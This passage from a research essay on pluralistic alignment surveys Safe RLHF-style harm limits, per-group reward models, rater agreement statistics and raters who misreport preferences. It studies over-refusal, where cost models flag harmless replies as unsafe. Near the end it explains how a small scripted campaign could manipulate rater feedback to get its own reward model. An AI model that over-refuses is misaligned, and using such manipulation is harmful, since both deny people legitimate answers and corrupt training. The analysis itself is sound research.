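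A limit broad enough to block B can still reasonably be defended, because a language model rarely knows who is using it, and hostile users could claim to belong to the group to obtain slurs. OpenAI uses similar reasoning about political persuasion. If the model tailored arguments to users who asked for them, anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This justification doesn't depend on taste, but it restricts harmless speakers because other people might lie. A developer who relies on it should say so, and should measure how often people would abuse an exception. If abuse is rare, or if the model can recognise it from the rest of the conversation, the argument for blocking B largely disappears.

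## Group reward models under a shared limit on harm

A written policy can forbid an answer, but it doesn't rank the answers it allows. The fifth view uses a separate model for each job. The group's reward model ranks answers by how much the group would like them, and a cost model shared by all groups scores how harmful each answer is. The user gets the highest-ranked answer with a low enough harm score.

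In the worked example, a limit of 0.2 would remove C, the demeaning answer, which has a true harm of 1. A minority user would get B, the reclaimed language, which does no harm. But this requires an accurate cost model. It also requires a limit on each answer, which the main training methods don't impose.

### Safe RLHF and the price of harm

*Safe RLHF* introduced this division of labour in 2023, though with one reward model for everybody. Raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to self-harm. They separately ranked answers by helpfulness, and these rankings were used to train the reward model R in the usual way.

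The researchers trained the cost model C on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. C should score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. To set the zero point, they treated each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between harmful and harmless, which scores exactly zero.

The researchers first wrote down a limit on every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee such a limit for everything a language model might write, so they settled for a limit on the average:

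$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

Here π is the language model, x a prompt, y an answer and τ the limit. (The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model also applies.) The Lagrangian method, a standard way to optimize under a constraint, turns the limit into a price λ for each unit of harm. Training then works as follows:

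1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and R and C score the answers.
2. The algorithm adjusts the language model to raise R − λC.
3. It compares a running average of the costs with τ. If the average is too high, it raises λ, and if the average is below the limit, it lowers λ.
4. It returns to step 1 with the new price.

The penalty for harm therefore keeps rising until a model that breaks the limit complies, while training can focus on helpfulness if the model is well inside the limit. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable penalty.

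Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small model with few safeguards, cut the share of its answers that raters labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. The raters' choices put the final model 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which means that raters would prefer its answers about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively.

### A limit on the average or on each answer

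Under an average limit, a model can give some harmful answers if enough of its other answers are harmless. In the worked example, the minority's language model can give C a fifth of the time and B the rest, for an average cost of exactly 0.2. Training pushes it to do so because the minority values C 0.2 more than B. The table compares the two kinds of limit, with accurate costs and with a cost model that wrongly scores B at 0.5.

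| Cost model | Limit of 0.2 applies to | Best policy for the minority | Minority's average utility | True average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Each answer | Always B | 0.80 | 0 |
| Accurate | The average | B 80%, C 20% | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Scores B at 0.5 | Each answer | Always A | 0.20 | 0 |
| Scores B at 0.5 | The average | A 60%, B 40% | 0.44 | 0 |

When harm is measured accurately, the average limit gains the minority only 0.04, and one in five of the language model's answers demeans the third group. When harmless speech is misread as harmful, the average limit is better for the minority because it still allows some of that speech.

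The effect of a limit on average harm also depends on whose answers are averaged. Suppose majority users make 80% of all requests and get A, which does no harm. If the limit covers everyone's answers together, minority users can get C every time and the average harm is still 0.2. A shared limit therefore has to hold at least within each group, if not for each answer.

Later work has mostly tightened the average limit without replacing it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with the risk that a model meets the limit only by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, holds some prompts back. It trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests it on the m held-back prompts and accepts it only if

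$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

where c̄ is the average cost in the test, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the old model. At a confidence level of 95%, t is about 1.65. A model that gives C in 18% of answers has an upper bound of 0.21 in a test of 400 prompts, so it fails a limit of 0.2. In a test of 2,500 prompts the bound is 0.19 and it passes. The developer can then be confident about the average, but the model still gives C in 18% of its answers.

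Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that an average can hide rare but severe harms. Their method, RAD, compares the full distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model, usually the starting model. Ideally, the new model has a lower harm score at every percentile, from its most harmless answers to its worst. The training measure adds up the improvements without subtracting any deterioration, so, as they note, a good result doesn't prove that the new model is better at every percentile. They report that RAD improves harmlessness over Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar prompts, with competitive helpfulness.

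RAD can also give extra weight to the worst answers. In the worked example, a limit of 0.2 on the average cost of the worst tenth of answers would allow C at most 2% of the time. But RAD's own standard is relative to a reference model. If that model gives A, B and C equally often, a new model could give C a third of the time without being worse than the reference at any percentile.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the changing penalty weight with a fixed one that applies only when the average harm score exceeds the limit. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a weight of 100 keeps the average at most 0.01 above the limit. The method also does not limit the harm of each answer, because training would then depend on the single worst answer and become brittle.

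That is a sound engineering reason, but it doesn't make an average the right standard for content like C. The four harmless answers before C don't reduce the harm to the people it demeans. An average makes more sense for harms that build up from many small contributions, such as a slight slant in news summaries.

### Applying the limit when the model answers

Retraining a language model for every group is expensive. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) describes LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and applies the penalty for harm while the model is answering. In the main version, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system shows the user the one with the highest R − λC.

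To set λ, the penalty on harm, the researchers collected 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for the value that just meets the limit on the average harm score. The search is quick because increasing λ never raises that average. For a small Llama model choosing among 20 answers, the average harm score with no penalty was −3.50 (lower is safer).

| Limit on average cost | Price λ | Average cost reached |
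|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No price is enough | – |

The penalty weight jumps near the end because the model seldom writes anything safer. At a weight of 17, a difference of 0.1 in harm score offsets a difference of 1.7 in reward. A group reward model would then have almost no influence, even over the choice among harmless answers, so a developer who sets the shared limit too strictly loses much of the benefit of group models.

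LARA would suit the combined view well, since a developer could keep one language model and one cost model and swap the reward model for each group. The weight on cost, λ, would also have to change between groups. For example, suppose a model starts out giving A, B and C equally often, and we apply the earlier formula for a trained model's odds, with β = 10 and reward minus λ times cost as the score. With the minority's reward model and λ = 0, the trained model gives C 88% of the time, and raising λ to about 0.34 lowers that to 20%. With the majority's reward model, C almost never appears, so λ should be zero.

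When separate reward and cost models scored the results, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the inference-time methods, though full Safe RLHF training did better still. When GPT-4o-mini scored them, changing the penalty on harm made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini not separating the two qualities well, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the separate models. That may be right, but the same result would appear if the cost model drew distinctions too fine to affect an outside judge's ratings.

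LARA inherits the limit on average harm, and guarantees it exactly only when the system chooses among complete answers. But a developer who already has 20 candidate answers can limit the harm of each one by discarding those the cost model scores above the limit, then letting the group's reward model rank the rest. If none is left, the model declines to answer. This avoids the training problem that led *Safe RLHF* to use an average, and the main remaining difficulty is the accuracy of the cost model.

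A limit on harm can also make a model less helpful. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only on safety data gave harmless answers 90.38% of the time but beat the original model on helpfulness in 35.90% of comparisons. A model trained only for helpfulness gave harmless answers 30.00% of the time and won 68.32% of the helpfulness comparisons. Training on both kinds of data at once brought these figures to 99.52% and 54.41%, so a developer can avoid much of the loss in helpfulness. Sampling more answers per prompt brought no further gain.

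### Who labels harm

If the cost model scores B at 0.5, a limit on each answer rules out B and leaves only A, without making anyone safer. Even a perfect reward model for the group would not change this, because the limit excludes B however highly the group ranks it. The people who label the cost model's training data therefore settle the dispute between the minority and the policy.

Such a misreading is plausible, since classifiers often label reclaimed words as abuse. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, one reply was that the character would need a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model gave this harmless reply 0.80, well into the unsafe range, while their own model gave it 0.05. The cost model also gave 0.70 to a refusal to help someone obtain secret government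 data, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

These cases are hand-picked, but Pandit and colleagues also trace the problem to training. When raters compare two harmless answers, they have to mark one as more harmful, and training pushes its harm score up. Five answers produce ten such comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues therefore train on yes-or-no labels alone, and the resulting cost model agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

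Better training doesn't settle how answers should be labeled. Pandit and colleagues label any answer with possible malicious uses as unsafe, whatever the user intends, and leave the question of intent for future work. Under that rule, B could well be labeled unsafe, because a bigot could use the same word.

The labelers for *Safe RLHF* had little room to disagree. Of roughly 200 candidates, the researchers kept the 70 who matched their answer key at least 90% of the time. They then checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and again required 90% agreement. One of the 14 harm categories includes "vulgar and offensive" language, and another covers discussions of divisive topics. This screening is a reasonable way to apply a policy consistently, but a candidate who often thought the policy wrong would have failed the entrance test, so we can't tell from the labels whether a group disagrees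 about what is harmful. The 2.45% figure likewise measures harm by the researchers' standard.

People who can observe the harm would be a better source of labels. For C, these are members of the third group, and for B, they are members of the group the word once targeted, which in this example is the minority itself. A developer could use jury learning to have these people judge harm, and leave questions of taste to the group reward models.

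If a group alone decides whether content harms it, the group can suppress criticism by labelling it harmful. For example, a religious organisation might label every account of abuse by its clergy as an attack on believers. So these labels need to be checked against other evidence.

Labellers also need context. The Safe RLHF cost model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so B gets the same score whether the user belongs to the minority or wants to insult it. Suppose B has a harm of 0 when the user is a member and 1 when the user is hostile. A model that can't distinguish the two should score B at 0.5 if half the people requesting it are hostile, but at 0.1, which passes, if one in ten is. Giving the cost model more information about the conversation or the platform could help it distinguish these users, though they may lie about who they are.

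A score of 0.5 can also hide disagreement, as when half the labellers find B very harmful and the other half see nothing wrong with it. A cost model that predicts a spread of scores, as in distributional preference learning, would help reveal this disagreement.

A rule that is cautious about uncertain scores may look neutral, but it would block more speech from groups whose language few labellers have assessed. Suppose labellers score answer B at 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the developer blocks any answer whose upper bound exceeds 0.2. With nine labels the bound is 0.29 and B is blocked, but with 100 labels it is 0.15 and B passes.

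### Safety settings that an organisation can change

A developer can let the limit vary instead of seeking one correct limit. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what it may and may not produce. One config, for a game company, allows slurs, threats and scenes with blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks. When asked under this config for a story about a character who opens a bar, the model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

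Only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, may submit a config. The model's provider then reviews it and changes it if necessary. This arrangement is similar to the tiers of authority that Kirk and colleagues propose. Ordinary users can use the adapted model but can't edit the config.

To test such models, Zhang and colleagues wrote five configs with 40 prompts each. An answer earns points for helpfulness if it complies with the config and loses them if it doesn't, while a refusal earns nothing. On a larger test set, a prompt designed to align GPT-4o-mini lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples lowered it further to 0.222. Training models on artificial examples of many configs worked better than prompting, even for configs they hadn't seen. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may follow written rules more reliably.

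In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the written rules with "control tokens", strings of numbers that the system places in front of the user's request to make the model refuse a category of content. They train a few tokens for each category without changing the language model itself. They tested five categories that might be unsuitable for minors (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex), using requests that ordinary models answer. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the tokens for one or four categories added.

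| Method | Correct refusals: one category, four categories | Mistaken refusals: one category, four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7%, 44.5% | 10.2%, 13.9% |
| Retraining part of the model | 99.4%, 98.9% | 7.3%, 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per category | 99.8%, 100.0% | 4.3%, 1.8% |

The two methods would help different people. A forum for the minority could submit a config that allows its reclaimed language, and a reviewer could accept it but strike out a clause that allows C. A minority user with no organisation would have nobody to submit one. MOSAIC, as tested, only adds restrictions to a model that would otherwise answer, so it can't restore B if the underlying model already refuses it. A developer would have to leave B out of the model's built-in refusals and control it with a switch.

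### Guaranteeing each group a minimum

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, bound harm without a cost model. They consider choices between two answers, and measure a person's welfare by how much better the language model's choices are for that person than tossing a coin. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with person n's weights listed in θₙ. The language model's whole effect on welfare is then described by one list of numbers, its "impact" ψ, and person n's welfare is the dot product θₙ·ψ.

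The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, which makes it easy to search for the best one that gives everybody a guaranteed minimum:

$$\max_{\psi} \; \sum_n w_n\,(\theta_n \cdot \psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b_n \;\text{ for every } n$$

Here wₙ is the weight of person n and bₙ is that person's floor. A group can also have a floor, based on its average preference. The solution is the same as giving extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below their floors.

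We can apply the same idea to the worked example by setting each group's floor at what it would get from a random choice among the three answers, which is 0.53 for the majority and 0.67 for the minority. The best policy then gives B 78% of the time, A 22% of the time, and never C, as if the minority's weight had risen from 0.2 to 0.53.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Pooled training and maximizing total welfare each left some people worse off than if answers had been chosen by coin toss. With welfare floors in place, nobody fell below the chosen minimum. Average welfare dropped as the floors rose, mainly because a small number of people had floors that were hard to meet. The guarantee depends on how accurate the assumption about utilities is, and here that assumption rested on 15 features.

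In this method, "harm" means a loss of welfare as judged by a rater's own preferences, which is not what a cost model measures. With the changed utilities from the discussion of max-min training, the majority values C at 0.3 and the minority values B at only 0.25. The minority's floor is now 0.48, and giving C 35% of the time reaches it with the least loss of welfare. A rule meant to limit harm would thus require the answer that demeans outsiders, because the outsiders have no floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors and whether the method can limit what one demographic group does to another.

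### How the three kinds of conflict would fare

None of these experiments placed separate group reward models under a shared cost model, so what follows is inference from how the parts work.

When people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, the group's preferred answer is allowed only if the cost model scores it within the limit. Nothing in the system checks whether the harm is real, and the cost model's mistakes are hard to notice. If it wrongly blocks B, users get the neutral answer A, which has a low cost on every safety test. A developer could look for such mistakes by recording how often the limit removes the answer that each group's reward model ranks first. A high rate wouldn't prove the group right, but it would show where to collect better evidence about harm.

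A single cost score doesn't separate harm to a group's own members from harm to others. Safe RLHF puts self-harm and hate speech on the same scale, so it would block advice on extreme fasting in the same way as abuse of strangers, although the case for overriding an adult's choice about their own body is weaker. Two cost models would allow a fixed limit on harm to others and a separate limit on harm to the user that an informed adult might be able to relax. Switches like MOSAIC's could also add restrictions, for example by letting a recovering gambler turn on the one for betting. A limit on average harm would be particularly dangerous here, because a vulnerable user might still get the harmful advice one time in five.

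The combined view works best for harm to outsiders. If the limit applies to each answer and the cost model is accurate, C stays blocked however much the minority wants it. A penalty alone doesn't offer this protection, because with λ fixed at 0.34, C would outscore B if the minority valued C at more than 1.14. A developer who relies on a penalty must therefore recalculate λ whenever a group's tastes change. The cost model also has to learn how C affects the people it demeans, so the developer would have to recruit some of them to label harm.

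## Do the raters form a group with a consistent preference?

Group reward models, reserved jury seats and max-min training all assume that some raters form a group with a preference of its own. If 20 of 100 raters pick the demeaning answer C, the developer needs to know whether they share one preference, whether they would choose the same way next week, and whether their choices reflect what they actually prefer. Without knowing this, the developer may train a group reward model on noise, a misunderstanding or an organised campaign.

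### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can mislead, because raters often agree by chance. Two raters who each mark a random 5% of answers as unsafe will agree on about 90% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is how often pairs of raters actually disagree, and D_e is how often they would disagree if each used the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. If two raters each mark 30% of answers as unsafe, they would disagree on 42% by chance. If they actually disagree on 30%, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.42, or 0.29. Alpha is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

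*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares alpha within a group to the same measure for pairs of one member and one outsider. The group association index is the first figure divided by the second. An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To see whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic details many times and count how often a random group scores as high.

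An example with invented numbers shows how to read these figures. A majority and a minority judge whether each of 100 answers is harmful. Both groups object to 20 abusive answers, but only the majority objects to answers that use the minority's reclaimed language. Members of the same group hold the same views. In two of the four cases, each rater makes random mistakes on a fifth of the answers.

| Case | Alpha within the minority | Agreement between the groups | Association index |
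|---|---|---|---|
| 40 disputed answers, no slips | 1.00 | 0.29 | 3.50 |
| 40 disputed answers, 20% slips | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.40 |
| 5 disputed answers, no slips | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| 5 disputed answers, 20% slips | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.09 |

Neither a low alpha nor an index close to 1 therefore proves that a group lacks a shared view. Careless rating can lower alpha to 0.26 even when all the members share the same view. In the last two cases, the groups are completely opposed, but on so few answers that the index stays close to 1. A developer should calculate agreement separately for the kind of content in dispute.

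### Agreement in real safety ratings

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. It contains over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The total is so large because each rater answered 16 or 24 separate safety questions about a conversation. 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers then dropped 19 of these raters for poor work.

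Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated the association index for the remaining 104 raters. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but some combinations of race and gender did.

| Group | Number of raters | Alpha within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Association index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
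| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men had the highest index, and the only one that stayed significant after correcting for multiple tests. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole dataset. We would expect this from a group that is more tolerant of disputed content, but the group had only nine people. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other, so a reward model trained "for Asian women" would have had few shared preferences to learn.

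A group can also have a high index when its members agree little with one another. In a second dataset, of social media posts rated by about 4,300 people in 21 countries, raters over 50 from China's wider cultural region had an index of 2.23. Their alpha was only 0.137, but the index was high because they agreed even less with outsiders. Sharing a political label doesn't guarantee cohesion either. In one comparison of how offensive raters found comments, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) reports an index of 0.635 for Democratic men.

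A later dataset, DIVE, has more raters in each small group. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, and had 20 to 30 of them rate each of 1,000 images together with the prompt that produced it. The researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Overall agreement was 0.24. The association index was 1.39 for Black raters born since the late 1990s, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.04 for women as a whole.

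Most differences between large groups were slight. When raters scored how harmful they personally found an image, a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. When they scored how harmful others would find it, the probability fell to 0.53. Raters seem to have some idea of how their own reactions differ from other people's.

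Rastogi and colleagues then looked for the images behind the differences. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and noted which images only the group would flag as unsafe. Of the 450 images concerning bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that other raters would probably have passed. That is about 5% or 6%, close to the invented example in which two groups disagree on 5 answers in 100. So groups can have a real disagreement about specific images even when the index is modest. But these groups were stricter than other raters, and a group that prefers content others find harmful would have to pass images that others flag.

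### Demographic groups or individuals

A person may have consistent views about harm that others of the same age, race or politics don't hold. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the same 150 requests to an AI model from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). The researchers chose mostly borderline requests and recorded each rater's demographic details, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

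Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers let traits interact, so that education could matter more for some people than for others. These figures come from separate statistical models, so they can't be added together. The figure for traits is low partly because of the study's design, since much of the variance is between requests, which raters' traits can't explain. But the trait models treated each person's 150 ratings as if they came from different people, which probably makes the effects of traits look more certain than they are.

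A rater's past scores were more useful. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a rater's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that rater's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 25.6 points when given all raters' average scores instead. With GPT-4.1, the errors were 19.6 and 25.4 points. A written summary of a rater's values helped GPT-4.1 less, with an error of 23.3 points.

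Raters must therefore have been fairly consistent from one request to the next. Some of this consistency may only reflect how they use the scale, since a person who gives high scores to everything is easy to predict. The results fit the earlier finding that demographic details add little to predictions of individual ratings. They support grouping people by their choices or modelling individuals.

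### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were abusive. Each answer had about three raters on average, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

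Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, which is a smaller difference than it may sound. Black raters had 44% higher odds than white raters of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

Alpha for toxicity within these groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 for both men and women. Ali and colleagues interpret these values as substantial variation within each group. They give no figures for agreement between groups, so we can't tell whether women agreed with other women any more than with men. The alpha for Black raters is also probably based on few answers that more than one of them rated, since 138 people gave 690 toxicity ratings across a pool of 1,761 answers.

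The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven small language models on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings for the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white raters' instead of Black raters' raised it by 0.046. The effects were statistically significant but small.

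How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference. The last column of the table shows how many labels each method could use, calculated from the study's totals.

| Way of combining ratings | Reduction in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
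| Take one rater's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | 0.039 | About 240 to 270 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, noting that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. But they didn't equalise the amount of training data, so the poor result for full consensus may simply come from discarding about 85% of the answers. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more convincing, because both produce one label per answer and averaging still did much better. One rater's strong dissent shifts the average even when it leaves the majority rating unchanged.

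This result supports counting dissenting ratings within a pooled model, since averaging is a form of pooling, but it doesn't show that groups need separate reward models. The scoring also limits what we can conclude from the study about disputed harms. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but if the experts and GPT-4o-mini all treat a reclaimed word as toxic, a model that has correctly learned that a minority uses the word harmlessly will score worse.

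### Preferences, slips and misread tasks

Raters can agree closely without expressing a preference. Suppose a poor translation of the instructions leads 20 raters to think they should pick the answer showing the worst a model can do. They would all choose C, disagree with everyone else, and make the same choices if asked again. Their association index would look like that of a united minority, even if none of them wanted to read C.

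The developer can catch such a mistake only by changing the question or asking for reasons. If the 20 raters stop choosing C once the instructions are clearer, they had misread the task. DIVE let raters answer "unsure", asked separately about their own reaction and other people's, and collected 5,372 written comments. Coyne similarly recommends splitting rating tasks into separate dimensions, each with a clear role for the rater. A developer could ask raters what they enjoy in one question and what the policy forbids in another.

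Another approach is to look at which principles a rater's choices follow. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) studies the freedom raters have when principles conflict. For example, a rater judging medical advice may have to choose between accuracy and reassurance. A group that regularly puts accuracy first shows a pattern others can understand and debate. Error becomes a more likely explanation when a group's choices often go against every relevant principle. Buyl and colleagues found that raters in two widely used safety datasets frequently made such arbitrary choices. However, the researchers choose the list of principles, so a group that cares about something missing from the list could seem arbitrary when it isn't.

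Some raters may have no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that ratings often fail to reflect one. It reasonably recommends that developers check whether people's preferences are stable before training personal reward models for them. The main analyses of DICES, DIVE, PluriHarms and Ali and colleagues' data compare ratings across items or between people, and don't test whether a person would give the same item the same rating a month later.

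Quality checks can remove raters who sincerely hold minority views along with careless ones. The DICES researchers excluded people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits, including some who gave the same rating on all five qualities. Most such people probably weren't paying attention, but someone who sincerely considers every conversation safe would also give them all the same label. A developer can reduce this risk by testing attention with questions unrelated to the disputed content.

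Disagreement with experts is an even less reliable sign of error. In DICES, the company's safety experts and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%.

### Why raters might exaggerate

Raters who know that their choices will shape a model may not report their preferences honestly. Training on pooled choices ranks answers roughly by Borda count, which gives raters a reason to exaggerate because they can help one answer by ranking its rivals lower.

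Suppose the minority in the worked example has 40 of 100 raters. Their honest ranking of the answers is C, B, A, while the other 60 raters rank them A, B, C. The Borda counts are 0.57 for A (the neutral answer), 0.50 for B (reclaimed language) and 0.43 for C, so A wins. If the minority instead claims to like B best, B's count rises to 0.63 and it wins. Each minority rater then gets an answer worth 0.8 to them instead of 0.2. The majority can retaliate by claiming to prefer C to B. A then wins again, but the count for C, the answer the majority likes least, is now 0.50 instead of the 0.43 it had when everyone was honest.

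A rater can also exaggerate a preference without changing which answer she ranks higher. Suppose she slightly prefers B to A and would normally choose B 55 times out of 100, giving it a net lead of 10. If she chooses B every time instead, its lead grows to 100, and her mild preference looks strong in the data.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. They prove that existing methods, including max-min training, fail this test. For one method that aims to maximize average welfare, they construct a case in which a single dishonest rater ruins the result for nearly everyone by pretending to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. Training then changes the whole model to fit this false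 preference.

Max-min training invites a different kind of exaggeration. Because it serves whichever group seems worst off, a group could gain by overstating its dislike of every answer except its favourite. In the worked example, if the minority's choices led its reward model to score both A and B at −1, max-min would pick C instead of B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, can do k times worse than the best possible model in some cases. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for everyone else. This is a worst case, though, and the loss would often be smaller.

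They therefore settle for a method under which, given extra assumptions, raters gain little by lying. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median across raters and, to allow for uncertainty, chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. Suppose five raters value humour at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. If the last rater claims to value it at 300, the average jumps from 1.8 to 61.2, but the median stays at 2. The method assumes that each feature can be adjusted independently of the others, which may not be true of real text.

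A median also ignores how strongly a sincere minority feels. In the worked example, 80 raters value B at 0.4 less than A, and 20 value it at 0.6 more. The median is −0.4 however much the 20 prefer B. This protects the majority from exaggerated ratings, but it also discards the strength of the minority's sincere preference, which was the case for B.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more hopeful result for a simplified setting where raters choose between two answers. If raters can change which answer they choose but not how consistently they choose it, ordinary pooled training approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each feature separately. This helps explain why exaggerated consistency is a problem, but it doesn't cover cases like the three-answer example, where the minority gained by lying about its order of preference.

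### How a few people could pose as a minority

An organised campaign could be more dangerous than a single rater who exaggerates. Twenty people following the same script would have an alpha close to 1, whereas none of the groups in DICES listed above exceeded 0.24. A clustering algorithm would easily identify them as a group, and the developer might then give them their own reward model. The campaign wouldn't need many people, since the most distinctive group in DICES had nine members and OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 raters.

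Paid raters are easier to check than the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers feedback from ordinary, anonymous users, where a developer can't rely on contracts, entrance tests or questions with known answers. Its method uses known differences in quality between models to weight each user's feedback. That may catch people who click at random, but it could miss a campaigner who judges most answers honestly and lies on only one subject. It might also give too little weight to a sincere user who dislikes the stronger model's cautious style.

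An and Du list three broader defences. Developers can use voting rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, model differences between raters so that attackers can't just shift the average, and collect richer answers than a choice between two options. The second defence protects the pooled model but may give a fake group the reward model it wants, one that reproduces its scripted preferences. An and Du also warn that a model in use changes the feedback it later receives. If a campaign succeeds once, people who dislike the result may leave, and the campaigners will then make up a larger share of the next round's raters.

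Research on strategic raters is largely theoretical and shows what manipulation could achieve more clearly than how often it happens. A practical check is to recruit a second sample of the supposed minority through a different channel, selecting people at random rather than accepting volunteers. If the preference is widespread in the group, it should appear again among people who have had no contact with the first sample. If it doesn't, the first raters may have coordinated their answers, misread the task or belonged to an unusual part of a larger community. The check is harder for groups that no list or survey can identify, such as the extreme fasters, because their members may be reachable only through the forums where a campaign would also start.

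## When communities and platform rules disagree about harm

Even if a second sample confirms that the minority sincerely prefers answer B, which uses reclaimed language, the developer still has to find out whether the policy correctly classifies B as harmful. Social media companies faced this problem before AI developers did, and researchers have studied several of their disputes with users.

### Reclaimed slurs

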